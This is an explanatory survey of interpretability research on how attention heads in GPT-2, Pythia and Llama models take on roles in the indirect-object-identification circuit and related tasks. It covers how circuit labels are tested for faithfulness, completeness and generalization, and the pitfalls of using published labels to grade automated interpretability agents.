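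The third case is a mid-layer head that looked like an odd-one-out detector on a clean test but did not always behave like one on ordinary text. The test sentences listed five cities as belonging to one country when one of them did not. In 98% of 185 sentences, the head attended from the country to the foreign city more than to any of the others. The weights were consistent with this, since a country's query pointed away from the keys of its own cities (a mean cosine similarity of −0.47) and was almost unrelated to those of other cities (+0.01). On ordinary text, however, many of the head's strongest examples did not fit this pattern, and some had nothing to do with places.

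In one puzzling example, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a", but this turned out to follow a similar pattern. The passage was about Zambia, and an earlier head had written information about Zambia at that "a". When the researchers changed "Ivory Coast" to "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08. A head can therefore look as if it has several jobs because it responds to information from earlier heads that a reader cannot see in the text.

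### Jobs spread over several heads

Several heads may also share a job, each doing part of it while taking part in other jobs as well. Researchers call this attention superposition. Kissane and colleagues cite a 2023 note by Adam Jermyn, Chris Olah and Tom Henighan for the concern that heads may be the wrong unit of analysis. They therefore trained their autoencoders on whole layers, so that a feature could combine the output of several heads.

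A limitation that Elhage and colleagues described in 2021 shows why a model might spread its work like this. Suppose a model should complete "keep … in" with "mind" and "keep … at" with "bay". A head that attends to "keep" from both "in" and "at" writes the same thing in both cases, because its OV circuit sees only "keep". If it raises "mind" and "bay", it also encourages "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". Two heads can solve the problem together, as in this invented example:

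| Text so far | Head P writes | Head Q writes | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| keep … in | bay +2 | mind +2, bay −2 | mind +2 |
| keep … at | bay +2 | nothing (it attends elsewhere) | bay +2 |

The sum is right both times, but neither head has a sensible role on its own. A researcher who studied only "keep … in" and measured the score of "mind" minus that of "bay" would find that head P contributes −2, which makes it look like a negative head. On "keep … at", where "bay" is the right answer, P would look like a mover, even though it does exactly the same thing in both texts. The idea of superposition is that a model with many such combinations could carry more functions than it has heads, with some interference between them.

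Superposition across heads is much harder to show in a real language model. Many heads often take part in one function, but they may simply be redundant. MAPS found 71 name-copying heads in GPT-2 xl, and removing 150 general word-copying heads lowered accuracy on a copying task only from 99% to 69%. If each of those heads copies words by itself, the function is repeated rather than superposed, because superposed heads make sense only in combination. A layer-wide autoencoder can find features that combine several heads' outputs, but to explain a shared job fully, researchers would also need to find the separate attention rules behind it.

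### When a second job makes a label wrong

If 90% of the heads in GPT-2 small have several jobs, most of the heads in the IOI circuit probably do too. Most of their labels can still be correct, because Wang and colleagues named the heads for what they do on sentences about two people and an object. Those sentences contain no web addresses or numbered images, so head 10.2's other jobs don't affect what it does on them. Finding that a head does something else on other text counts against its label only if the label is meant to describe the head on all text.

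The difference matters when someone uses a head's label outside the task it came from. If head 10.2 becomes active on a web page, a researcher cannot conclude that the model is moving a name. Removing the head to stop it from copying names will also make the model worse at completing web addresses.

A head with two jobs is harder to analyze when it does both in the same prompts. For example, knocking out head 1.4 in the docstring model everywhere removes both of its contributions, so the result can't be predicted from either the label "previous-token head" or the label "induction head". The researchers could separate the two contributions because they occur at different positions. The opposing effects of the duplicate-token heads in the IOI circuit are harder to separate because both start at the second John.

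Sometimes a head seems to do a second job only because its label was too narrow. This was the case for head 10.7 in GPT-2 small, and it may be for the multiple-choice head in Claude Haiku 3.5 and the IOI induction heads 5.5 and 6.9. *Beyond Components* describes parts of 6.9 as discriminating between numbers because they attend to "14" in prompts such as "The treaty lasted from the year 1314 to the year 13". But "14" is the token that followed the earlier "13", so ordinary induction would produce the same attention.

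## Whether roles hold on other inputs, tasks, models and training stages

The evidence for the IOI classes comes mostly from one fully trained model reading sentences built from 15 templates. Researchers have since changed the sentences, the task, the model and the stage of training, and often conclude that the circuit generalises. This can mean three different things:

- **The same head keeps its role.** For example, head 8.6 still steers the name movers away from a repeated name.
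- **The same role exists somewhere.** Some head does the steering, but it may be a different one.
- **The model runs the same algorithm.** It detects a repeated name, turns attention away from it and copies the name that remains, whichever heads do the work.

A head may keep its role on an input where that role leads to the wrong answer, and a model may run the same algorithm with different heads. Claims that a finding holds across separately trained models make sense only for roles and algorithms, because head 8.6 in one model has no special relation to head 8.6 in another.

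### Prompts that repeat both names

The circuit's algorithm discards any repeated name, so it gives no answer when both names appear twice. In 2022, Wang and colleagues used this to write harder prompts for GPT-2 small, inserting a sentence like "Mary had a good day" before the part where John gives something. As a control, they made John the subject of the inserted sentence instead.

| Prompts | Logit difference | Probability of Mary | John scored above Mary |
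| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary IOI | 3.55 | 0.49 | 0.7% |
| One more mention of John | 3.64 | 0.59 | 0.4% |
| One more mention of Mary | 1.23 | 0.36 | 23.4% |

The control shows that an extra sentence alone doesn't hurt performance. Repeating Mary's name does, but the model still prefers her name in more than three quarters of cases, while a model that discarded both names would have to guess. Wang and colleagues saw the S-inhibition heads attend to both the second Mary and the second John, which fits the claim that the heads keep their role and act on any repeated name. The algorithm as stated doesn't explain why the model still usually gets the answer right.

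Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, looked for the explanation by testing the 26-head circuit in GPT-2 small on two sets of 200 prompts, one mentioning Mary twice and the other three times. They mean-ablated everything outside the circuit and compared the results with those of the full model. The circuit did better than the full model, although it should have failed on these prompts. With three Marys, its logit difference was 3.17, compared with 1.23 for the full model.

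The testing method produced this result. The 2022 circuit specifies token positions as well as heads, and its duplicate-token and induction heads receive input only at the second John. The test ablates every other path into them, so these heads never detect that Mary is repeated too. The test therefore supplies the information about which name to avoid. Nainani and colleagues call this "S2 hacking". It cannot occur on ordinary IOI prompts, where John is the only repeated name, so the original tests could not have revealed it.

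They then restored the paths from the later mentions of Mary to the duplicate-token and previous-token heads. This took ten new connections for each extra mention and brought the circuit much closer to the model.

| Prompts | Full model | Original circuit | Extended circuit | Connections in the extended circuit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary IOI | 3.484 | 3.119 | – | 110 (original) |
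| Mary twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.621 | 120 |
| Mary three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 0.974 | 130 |

The extended circuits use the same 26 heads as the original, and 92% and 85% of their connections come from it. Since the researchers built them by adding to the original circuit, this overlap alone is weak evidence. Their path patching is more convincing because it retested every head in the model on the new prompts. The same name movers and S-inhibition heads had the largest effects, and no new head had a comparable effect. The heads that help the model when they act at the second John had the opposite effect when they acted at the second Mary. Heads that mark any repeated name for suppression should behave this way, so this is good evidence that individual heads keep their roles. The extended circuits still reproduce less than 80% of the model's logit difference, compared with 90% for the original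 circuit on ordinary prompts, so they leave out more of what the model does.

### Where members of a class differ

The new prompts also revealed differences between heads that had looked alike. For each head in the full model, Nainani and colleagues compared its attention to tokens that would lead the head to suppress John with its attention to tokens that would lead it to suppress Mary.

| Class | Treats both names about equally | Favours suppressing John | Favours suppressing Mary |
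| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | – | – |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.9 | 6.9 | 5.8 |
| S-inhibition heads | 8.6 | 7.3, 7.9, 8.10 | – |

The duplicate-token heads respond to both repeated names. Three of the four S-inhibition heads do not, which probably explains why the model still tends to choose Mary. These three must use some information besides repetition. They could respond to the subject of the last clause or to the repeated name nearest the end, since the second John is both in these prompts. On ordinary IOI prompts, where only one name repeats, a head that suppresses any repeated name would behave the same as one that suppresses only the latest.

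The model also does better when Mary comes before John in the opening clause. Nainani and colleagues suggest that previous-token head 2.2 helps decide which repeated name to suppress, because it attends mainly to whichever name comes first. But the known circuit implies the opposite. If 2.2 records the name Mary more strongly, the induction heads should detect its repetition more easily and the S-inhibition heads should suppress it more, which would lower the logit difference. The researchers chose 2.2 largely for its attention pattern and left a fuller study of the mechanism to later work.

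In August 2026, a researcher tested GPT-2 small on prompts with a repeated name that is irrelevant to who gives or receives the drink. In 128 matched pairs of prompts, John and Mary went either to "Mary Park" or to a park with a neutral name such as "Cedar Park". With "Mary Park", the logit difference was only 0.23 lower on average, and accuracy fell from 95.4% to 94.5%, a difference of about one prompt.

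The duplicate-token heads responded to the park's name almost as they do to a real second mention. They placed 0.53 to 0.57 of their attention on the earlier Mary, compared with practically none in the control prompts. The S-inhibition heads mostly kept attending to the second John. One did not react, while two shifted noticeably towards the park's name but still attended more to John. The name movers still attended mostly to Mary. So the duplicate-token heads keep their role here, but their signal is not enough to make the model avoid a name. This counts against the literal version of the algorithm, which removes every duplicated name. The experiment measured attention without patching any heads, so it doesn't show what the S-inhibition heads respond to.

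The negative name movers shifted towards the Mary in the park's name far more than the ordinary name movers did, which the researcher could not explain. Copy suppression may be the reason. Copy-suppression heads attend to earlier copies of the word the model predicts, and when it predicts Mary, the prompt contains two, one of them in the park's name. If this explanation is right, the negative name movers also keep their role on the new prompts, under McDougall and colleagues' broader description of that role.

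### A different task in GPT-2 medium

Merullo and colleagues (2023) tested whether roles hold across tasks by comparing IOI with the Colored Objects task, where the model might have to give the colour of a pencil described alongside two other objects. GPT-2 small did poorly on this task, so they used GPT-2 medium and first had to check whether it has an IOI circuit. In a preliminary look in 2022, Wang and colleagues had found that some of the heads that directly affect GPT-2 medium's output don't attend to the two names.

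Merullo and colleagues found all the main parts of the IOI circuit in the larger model. The model has heads that detect the repeated name, inhibition heads (12.3, 13.4 and a third that the paper numbers both 13.13 and 13.14) and many mover heads, including 15.14, 16.15 and 18.5. This supports the claims that the same roles exist in another model and that this model runs much the same algorithm. One difference is that the negative head 19.1 lowers the score of John instead of Mary.

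They then traced the Colored Objects circuit in the same model and compared the most important 2% of heads at each step. Of the 32 heads in either circuit, 25 were in both. The shared heads include most of the movers, which copy a name in one task and a colour in the other, and the heads that detect repetition. In Colored Objects, the repeated word is an object, such as "pencil", that the question mentions again.

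The remaining seven heads account for the main difference between the circuits. IOI uses the three inhibition heads and 19.1. Colored Objects instead uses three "content gatherers" (11.6, 11.7 and 12.15), which attend from the end of the prompt to the question and pass on which object the question is about. Blocking these heads' attention to the question lowered accuracy from 49.6% to 35%, close to chance for three colours. Doing the same to three random heads from those layers left accuracy at 49.9% on average. Detecting a repetition therefore helps the movers find what to copy in Colored Objects, whereas in IOI it helps them avoid copying the wrong thing. The heads keep their roles across the two tasks, but the circuits implement only partly the same algorithm.

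The inhibition heads are still active in Colored Objects, but they don't help. They spread their attention over the answer to the worked example at the start of the prompt and all three colours in the question, without favouring the wrong ones. Replacing their output improved the logit difference by around 1–3%.

Merullo and colleagues reasoned that if these heads have the same role as in IOI, making them attend to the right words should improve the model's answers. For each prompt, they forced the three inhibition heads and head 19.1 to split their attention equally between the two wrong colours, and let the rest of the model run normally.

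| Heads redirected to the wrong colours | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative head 19.1 only | 78.1% |
| Three inhibition heads only | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

The change corrected about 441 of the model's 504 mistakes on 1,000 prompts and introduced no new ones. The effect on the mover heads is better evidence about roles. Although their attention was not changed directly, they attended less to the wrong colours (by 8.7% on average) and as much or more to the right one. Their direct contribution to the correct answer roughly tripled, and across the model, the heads that had mattered most for the output tended to gain most (a rank correlation of 0.69). An accidental rise in accuracy would be unlikely to produce this chain of effects, which could be predicted from the IOI circuit even though the words here are not names and the task has no indirect object.

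The experiment shows that these heads can have the same effect on the movers in both tasks, but not that they attend for the same reasons, since the researchers set their attention by hand. The OV half of the role and its connection to the movers therefore carried over, but the QK half did not. Head 12.3 also directly lowers the score of the word it attends to, so a small part of the gain may not pass through the movers. Merullo and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the model can't make the correction itself because the content gatherers' output comes too late for the inhibition heads to use.

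### How far the overlap goes

Merullo and colleagues chose the two tasks for their similarity, since both involve choosing from a list of words in the prompt. They also traced circuits for two tasks that work differently. In one, GPT-2 medium has to complete the end year of an event with a number later than its start year. Only three of the 18 components in that circuit also belong to the IOI circuit, and MLPs do most of the computation.

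In the other task, the model has to name a country's capital. The circuit for this task shares four of its 16 components with both IOI and Colored Objects, and all four are mover heads. In "The capital of France is", these heads attend to "France" but raise the score of "Paris". Their role is therefore the same as in the other two tasks if "mover" means taking information from one position and adding it to the output, but not if it means copying a word. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* helps explain this, since its searches of head weights show that many name-moving heads in GPT-2 medium also map countries to capitals. The MLPs at the country's position also contribute.

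In larger models, the two original tasks share fewer heads. Of the ten heads with the greatest direct effect on IOI, five are also among the top ten for Colored Objects in GPT-2 Large, but none are in GPT-2 XL. Merullo and colleagues found that four of GPT-2 XL's IOI heads still act as movers on Colored Objects and one as a negative mover, so a head can keep its role on a task that depends mainly on other heads. They suggest that larger models have more routes to the same result, so two tasks are less likely to use the same one. This part of their work traced only the heads that write directly to the output, so it does not establish whether the rest of the circuit is similar.

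### Different circuits for the same computation

Lists of important heads can differ even when the task stays the same. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such differences mean in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In its simple copying task, the model reads five random words, a target word, ten other words and the first five again, and should then predict the target.

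The researchers varied only how common the words were in the models' training data. They used four frequency bands and a mixed condition, drew three sets of words for each, and ran an automatic search that deletes every connection whose removal barely changes the output. This gave 75 circuits, 15 for each of the five models.

The circuits looked different. In the largest model, two circuits from different bands shared 37% of their combined connections on average. But two circuits from the same band shared only 39%, so most of the variation came from repeating the search on a new sample of words. The differences between bands also had little effect on what the circuits could do:

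- The researchers took the connections that all five conditions had in common and added the ones that appeared in only one band. These improved accuracy on the other bands 81% to 97% as much as on their own.
- Connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' accuracy in every model above 70 million parameters.
- In those larger models, when the researchers moved the internal state for one prompt into a run on another, the model predicted the first prompt's target at least 95% of the time, even across bands.

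Makou and colleagues conclude that the models use one mechanism and that the search returns one of many subsets that can carry it out. This supports the claim about the algorithm and weakens a common argument against the claim about heads, because the model may still use a head that appears in the circuit for one set of prompts but not for another. A circuit can also seem more complete than it is. Keeping every outgoing connection of each chosen component, instead of only those the search selected, raised apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points.

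The result is limited because the circuits treat all token positions together, so they can't show whether a head does different jobs at different positions, and because the task is simpler than IOI. In a smaller repeat with subject–verb agreement, circuits again differed between bands but mostly worked across them. To check that their methods could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small models to follow two rules that relied on different components, and the methods distinguished the two.

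Changing a sentence's structure may have deeper effects than changing how common its words are. Makou and colleagues describe related work from 2026 by Franco and others, who found that different IOI templates produce systematically different circuits in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B. The same head can keep its role as a name mover across templates even when different internal signals control it.

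### A rule for assigning roles

A comparison across 75 circuits requires a way to label heads without inspecting each one by hand. Makou and colleagues labelled all 1,088 heads in the five models by a fixed rule, using attention from the final position of the copying prompts:

1. Measure how much attention the head gives to the preceding token, to the start of the text and to the earlier copy of the current token. Divide these by 0.20, 0.30 and 0.15 respectively.
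2. If the largest result is above 1 and at least 1.5 times the next largest, label the head "previous token", "start of text" or "induction" accordingly.
3. Otherwise, label it "diffuse" if its attention has an entropy of at least 3 bits, which is the spread of equal attention to eight tokens.
4. If its attention is more concentrated than that, use the role with the highest score if the score is above its threshold, and "diffuse" if it is not.

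This rule's "induction" label requires a head to attend to the earlier copy of the current token, rather than to the token after that copy. Wang and colleagues would call such a head a duplicate-token head. Makou and colleagues note this difference and also classify the heads by the usual criterion. The two versions agreed on 86.9% of heads.

That figure overstates how well the two versions agree about induction heads, because most heads attend to the start of the text or have diffuse attention, and both versions can easily give those heads the same label. The published percentages correspond to only 27 heads labeled "induction" under the first version, while 100 heads show the usual induction pattern, so at least 73 of those 100 had some other label. A one-token difference in the definition can change the number of heads counted as having a role in each model severalfold.

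The labels also depend on the sample and the thresholds. They matched for 77% to 87% of heads across the three sets of words, and halving or doubling the thresholds changed 7% to 35% of the labels. They are still informative about groups of heads. Heads with the usual induction pattern were concentrated in the part of the circuit shared by all five conditions. Previous-token heads were also overrepresented there, and start-of-text heads were underrepresented. So the roles recur across conditions more reliably than the full list of connections.

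### The circuit during training

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed the IOI circuit through training checkpoints of Pythia models. They found that heads join and leave the circuit during training, and asked whether the algorithm changes with them.

Makou and colleagues first worked out by hand how Pythia-160M solves the task at the end of training, then designed measures of whether a model still performs each step and applied them to copies saved earlier in training. To test the inhibition heads, for example, they removed information about the repeated name's position but kept information about which name it was. In the trained model, this lowered the logit difference and moved the name movers' attention from Mary to John, much as in GPT-2 small. They summarise the overall result as a stable algorithm with fluctuating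 components, which supports the claim that the model keeps running the same algorithm, though not always with the same heads.

The measures were also high in larger Pythia models. Tigges and colleagues found name movers, S-inhibition heads and copy-suppression heads in the circuits of all the models they examined. All the circuits also used duplicate-token heads except that of Pythia-160M, where induction heads may detect the repetition instead. A model can therefore lack one of the IOI classes and still perform the broader algorithm.

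Some roles also appear at a similar point in training when researchers retrain a model from different random starting weights. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) found that heads attending to the previous token formed after roughly the same amount of training in several runs of Pythia-14M. This supports the claim that the role exists somewhere in each model, but it does not show that these heads contribute to the same circuit.

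Early in training, before the algorithm has formed, models favor the repeated name over the correct one. *Detection Without Suppression* (2026), a study presented at ICML, found that accuracy on IOI fell below chance before recovering in all 15 training runs it examined, across two model families and three sizes. Dahiya and Blondin found the same phase in Pythia.

To test the effect of the repetition, the study replaced the second John with a name that had not appeared before. This raised the logit difference by 0.94 during the low point and lowered it by 4.13 after the recovery, so the repetition first pushes the model towards John and later away from him. The same replacement at another position changed nothing.

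The information that a name is repeated is available throughout training. In Pythia-160M, a linear classifier could detect the repetition from the model's activity at the second "John" with 99% accuracy when the model chose the right name only 41% of the time. The classifier also reached about 89% on an untrained model with random weights, so its high accuracy is little evidence that duplicate-token or induction heads had already formed. But it does suggest that the model lacks a way to use the information at this stage. Ablating the S-inhibition heads did not yet have large effects, which suggests that they are the missing part.

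These findings are compatible with a stable algorithm if it becomes stable once the circuit has formed. Before then, the heads that later inhibit John exist but don't yet have that role, so it would be wrong to give them the labels they have in the trained model.

By the end of training, the S-inhibition heads contributed 10.8 times as much to the logit difference as the name movers. This ratio may overstate the gap, because self-repair like that in GPT-2 small would make the name movers look less important than they are.

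## What is lost when heads are replaced by their class names

A description in seven classes leaves things out even for GPT-2 small on ordinary IOI prompts. Wang and colleagues measured part of this loss in 2022 by testing how well their circuit could replace the whole model.

### Three tests for a circuit

Let M be the full model, C the circuit, and F the average logit difference. F(C) is the score after mean-ablating every head outside the circuit, and C∖K is the circuit with a further set of heads, K, removed. Wang and colleagues set three criteria:

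- Faithfulness: the circuit does the task about as well as the model, so |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- Completeness: the two stay close when they lose the same heads, so |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small for every set K of circuit heads.
- Minimality: every head v in the circuit matters in at least one situation, so there is some set K without v for which |F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)| is large.

Completeness is needed because models contain redundant mechanisms. Suppose a model has two identical mechanisms for a task and either is enough. A circuit with only one of them is perfectly faithful. But if a researcher removes that mechanism from both the circuit and the model, the circuit fails while the model still performs the task using the other. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) calls this arrangement an OR gate. It distinguishes OR gates from AND gates, where a component needs both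 inputs, and ADDER gates, where the two inputs add up. A faithfulness test can detect a missing input to an AND gate because the circuit breaks at once, but a missing input to an OR gate has no visible effect until the other input is removed.

The 26-head circuit has a faithfulness score of 87%, which corresponds to a gap of 0.46. Wang and colleagues compared it with a simpler 13-head circuit made up of the name movers, the S-inhibition heads, the previous-token heads, two induction heads and two duplicate-token heads. The simpler circuit has no backup or negative heads, but its gap is only 0.1, so it is more faithful than the detailed one.

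This is probably because the simple circuit's omissions cancel out. Leaving out the negative name movers raises the logit difference, while leaving out heads that support Mary lowers it. Faithfulness compares only the totals, so a circuit that omits equal amounts of help and harm scores well. The completeness test detects these omissions. Without its name movers, the simple circuit has no heads left to copy a name, whereas the full model loses only 5% of its logit difference because of self-repair. The full model scored much higher than the simple circuit when random sets of heads or whole classes were removed.

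Averaging over prompts can hide errors in the same way. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, while the circuit's is 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so the circuit recovers 100% of the model's score without matching it on either prompt. Averaging the percentages for each prompt (75% and 200%) instead gives 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences before computing the percentage. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* found that computing the percentages first gives substantially higher figures for the real circuit too. The middle half of the single-prompt scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers were in the tens of thousands of percent.

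Other choices in the test also changed the score. The same paper obtained a median well above 100% when it cut connections instead of whole heads and kept the circuit's token positions, which is troubling because this version of the test is closest to what Wang and colleagues claimed. Ablating heads at every position gave lower scores. The circuit also scored higher on prompts that mention the subject first, and its score rose steadily as more prompts went into the averages used for ablation. The 87% therefore applies only to one version of the test, and a difference of a few tenths between two circuits is weak evidence about which explains the model better.

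### Removing heads across classes

A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million possible subsets, so Wang and colleagues could check only a sample. They tried ten random sets, each of the seven classes, and ten sets from a greedy search, which builds up K one head at a time. Random sets and whole classes gave only small gaps, while the greedy search gave gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. (This is a different quantity from the 87% for faithfulness, where a high figure is good.)

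At each step, the search picked ten of the remaining heads at random and added one of them to K. According to the main text, Wang and colleagues chose the heads to widen the gap between circuit and model. The pseudocode in the appendix instead selects the head whose removal changes the circuit's own score most, without using the model's score. If they ran the search as printed, one aimed at the gap might find a larger gap. In either case, 3.09 is the largest gap they found, and larger ones may exist.

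They listed four of the sets that the search produced, without giving the gap for each:

| Heads removed | Classes they come from |
| --- | --- |
| 2.2, 4.11, 5.5, 10.7 | Both previous-token heads, one induction head, one negative name mover |
| 2.2, 5.5, 5.8, 9.6, 9.9 | One previous-token head, two induction heads, two name movers |
| 4.11, 5.8, 8.6, 9.9, 10.7, 11.10 | One previous-token head, one induction head, one S-inhibition head, one name mover, both negative name movers |
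| 2.2, 3.0, 5.8, 9.9, 10.7, 11.2, 11.10 | One previous-token head, one duplicate-token head, one induction head, one name mover, both negative name movers, one backup name mover |

The set in the top row contains heads 2.2 and 4.11, which make up the whole previous-token class, plus one induction head and one negative name mover. Removing the previous-token class alone left the circuit and the model in close agreement, yet the search singled out this larger set. Passing the test for each class separately therefore does not guarantee that the circuit will still match the model when parts of several classes are removed.

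The gap must come from what the circuit leaves out, which includes the other 118 heads and the circuit's own heads at token positions where it does not use them. All four sets include at least one previous-token head and one induction head, so the missing parts may help detect the repeated name. Wang and colleagues did not trace the cause and said the mixed sets are hard to interpret.

The diagram of seven classes presents each class as a unit, which implies that a researcher can treat each step, such as detecting the repeat or steering the name movers, as either happening or not. Removing a whole class tests this reasoning because it disables every listed head for one step. Removing the mixed sets leaves most steps partly working, and the diagram then gives poor predictions. There is no reason to expect damage to a real model, for example from pruning or further training, to follow the boundaries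 between classes.

The comparison with the simpler circuit supports this reading. Adding 13 heads, most of them backup heads, made that circuit much more complete when Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads or whole classes. But the two circuits had similarly large gaps under the greedy search. The added classes seem to have repaired the kinds of failure the researchers had thought to look for.

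### How unequal the members are

A class name also obscures differences between its members, which the minimality results show are not interchangeable. Wang and colleagues tested the S-inhibition heads, like the early heads, by removing the whole class and restoring one member at a time, but they removed the name movers and most of the backup heads one after another. The table gives each head's contribution as the difference between the scores with and without it.

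| Class | Contribution of each head | How measured |
| --- | --- | --- |
| S-inhibition heads | 8.10: 0.77; 7.9: 0.68; 8.6: 0.62; 7.3: 0.19 | Restored alone |
| Induction heads | 5.5: 1.15; 6.9: 0.49 | Restored alone |
| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1: 1.30; 0.10: 1.06; 3.0: 0.45 | Restored alone |
| Previous-token heads | 4.11: 0.97; 2.2: 0.44 | Restored alone |
| Name movers | 9.9: 0.36; 10.0: 0.35; 9.6: −0.20 | Removed in this order |
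| Backup name movers | 10.10: 0.23; 10.6: 0.23; 10.2: 0.16; 10.1: 0.12; 11.2: 0.42; 9.7: 0.14 | Removed in this order, after the name movers |

(The table leaves out the fuzzy induction heads 5.8 and 5.9, the negative name movers, and backup heads 9.0 and 11.9, which were tested with other sets of heads missing.)

Only differences between scores are safe to use here, because the complete circuit's score is 2.62 when inferred from the original table but about 3.10 in the faithfulness test. Wang and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy.

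The circuit scores 0.24 with all four S-inhibition heads removed. Restoring 8.10 raises the score to 1.01, a gain of 0.77, while restoring 7.3 raises it to 0.43, a gain of 0.19. The average gain is 0.57, so someone who knew only the class name would expect three times the gain that 7.3 actually gives. This fits the other evidence that 7.3 contributes the least of the four. Among the induction heads, 5.5 contributes more than twice as much as 6.9.

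The four gains for the S-inhibition heads add up to 2.26. If the complete circuit scores 2.62, restoring all four together adds 2.38, so their effects are nearly additive. If it scores 3.10, restoring them adds 2.86, so the heads do noticeably more together than separately. Because the two baselines differ, it is unclear whether the heads in this class work together or are just similar heads with separate effects.

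The measured effect of removing a name mover depends even more on circumstances. Removing 9.9 lowers the score from 2.62 to 2.26, and then removing 10.0 lowers it to 1.91, but removing 9.6 last raises it to 2.11. Wang and colleagues still counted 9.6 as necessary because they measured minimality by the size of the change, regardless of its sign. That makes sense for the negative name movers, which are supposed to lower the logit difference, but 9.6 is supposed to raise it. In the intact model, 9.6's direct effect strongly favours Mary, so the rise does not show that the head is harmful there. When 9.6 is the last name mover left, removing it probably prompts enough self-repair to outweigh the loss. Its measured contribution would almost certainly be different if it had been removed first.

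The class name is also a poor guide to backup head 11.2. Removing it causes a drop of 0.42, more than removing name mover 9.9 does, although 11.2 favours John in the undamaged model. Two other backup heads, 9.0 and 11.9, contribute almost nothing.

We cannot use these numbers to rank heads across classes, because each test removed different heads. Restoring one duplicate-token head with the rest of its class removed is not comparable to removing one name mover while others remain. Even a table of scores for individual heads therefore needs to list which other heads were removed for each score.

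### Published labels as an answer key

The loss of detail has practical consequences when later researchers treat the labels as correct answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* used labels this way to evaluate an AI system meant to automate circuit analysis, then examined where the comparison went wrong. The system gave Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.1 a set of prompts and a list of the components in a known circuit. For each component, the model proposed hypotheses, ran experiments on attention, output and patching, and wrote a description. It then sorted the components into groups. A second language model, OpenAI's GPT-5, judged which published description matched each of Claude's.

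The comparison covered six circuits. For IOI in GPT-2 small, the answer key contained 18 heads in six classes and omitted the eight backup heads, so the comparison never tested the system on the class whose members differ most from one another. A good score on this key would therefore be weak evidence of how the system handles untidy cases.

The system came fairly close to the published analyses but usually did not match them perfectly. Letting it choose its own experiments gave no consistent advantage over giving the same model a fixed set of results to interpret. Some of the disagreements came from problems in the published analyses themselves. In Pythia-160M, earlier work had labelled head 2.6 a previous-token head in the IOI circuit. On 150 passages of varied text, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases, excluding attention to the start of the text. This result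 casts doubt on the label as a general description but does not refute it for IOI prompts, where it was first applied.

A larger example comes from a Llama-7B circuit for tracking which object is in which box. The published analysis puts 40 heads in one class, the "value fetchers", which are supposed to attend to the correct object and copy it. The 2026 paper tested all 40 on 500 prompts. Only 12 attended most to the correct object on more than half of the prompts. Head 15.5 did so on 90% of them and head 14.13 on 2%. For five heads, the top word in the output was a wrong object from the prompt more than half the time. An AI system that described those heads accurately would lose marks if graded against the published classes.

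Matching the key may also reflect memory instead of analysis. When asked about the IOI circuit without being given any experimental results, Claude Opus 4.1 listed most of the heads with their correct roles, but wrongly added 1.4 and 2.2 to the duplicate-token heads. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the circuit, with more mistakes. On the box-tracking task, Claude did not recognise the published circuit but still guessed an algorithm much like the published one. With so few well-known circuits, a plausible guess has a good chance of being marked correct.

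One test of how much the system relied on evidence mixed its experimental results with randomly shuffled ones, using the formula (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result. Accuracy on IOI hardly changed at moderate noise levels but fell substantially once α exceeded 0.7. The system must therefore have used the results to some extent, since noise would not have affected answers drawn from memory alone. It is unclear whether accuracy held up under moderate noise because the system fell back on memory or because the real pattern was still visible.

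An answer key for circuit-search methods can be misleading even when the model's mechanism is known. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* showed this with tiny transformers that researchers compile from a written program instead of training. One of them computes the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. One of its attention heads uses token positions, which are the same for every input. Replacing the head's input with its value on another text leaves this information intact, so the connection looks unnecessary. Replacing it with zeros destroys the information, so the connection looks essential. An earlier comparison used a key that assumed replacement with zeros but searched for circuits by swapping in values from other inputs, and the search methods appeared to make errors. When the key matched the replacement method and all three search methods worked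 on connections, they recovered the circuit perfectly.

The IOI classes depend on method in the same way. Because mean ablation preserves the information that the next word should be a name, the circuit explains how GPT-2 small selects between Mary and John, but not how it comes to predict a name at all. A method that finds the heads responsible for predicting a name would be penalised for differing from the 26-head list, although it might be right.

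### Whether better labels would help

Despite these losses, the class names deserve some trust because they have led to correct predictions. Wang and colleagues correctly predicted from their account that repeating Mary's name would cause the model to make errors, although they concede that someone could have found such prompts without knowing the circuit. The repair of GPT-2 medium's errors on Colored Objects is stronger evidence, because it required knowing which heads to redirect and where. Both predictions concern the direction of an effect. The names are much less reliable for predicting its size, or what will happen when several heads change together.

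Replacing each name with scores would preserve the differences within a class. Yamagiwa and colleagues partly did this for BLOOM-560M and Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct when they ranked heads by their scores for duplicate-token, previous-token and induction attention before assigning classes. Several heads scored highly for each class, as in GPT-2 small. *Cognitive Mirrors* (2025) scored the heads of Llama3.1-8B-instruct for their importance to eight functions involved in reasoning. Fewer than 7% of the heads had scores above 0.001. The paper then masked heads to test whether the high-scoring ones mattered. Unlike a single label, eight scores can show that a head contributes to several functions. But the main advantage of classes is that they let a person keep the whole circuit in mind, and a long list of numbers does not. The scores also describe each head separately, so they could not have predicted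 the mixed sets.

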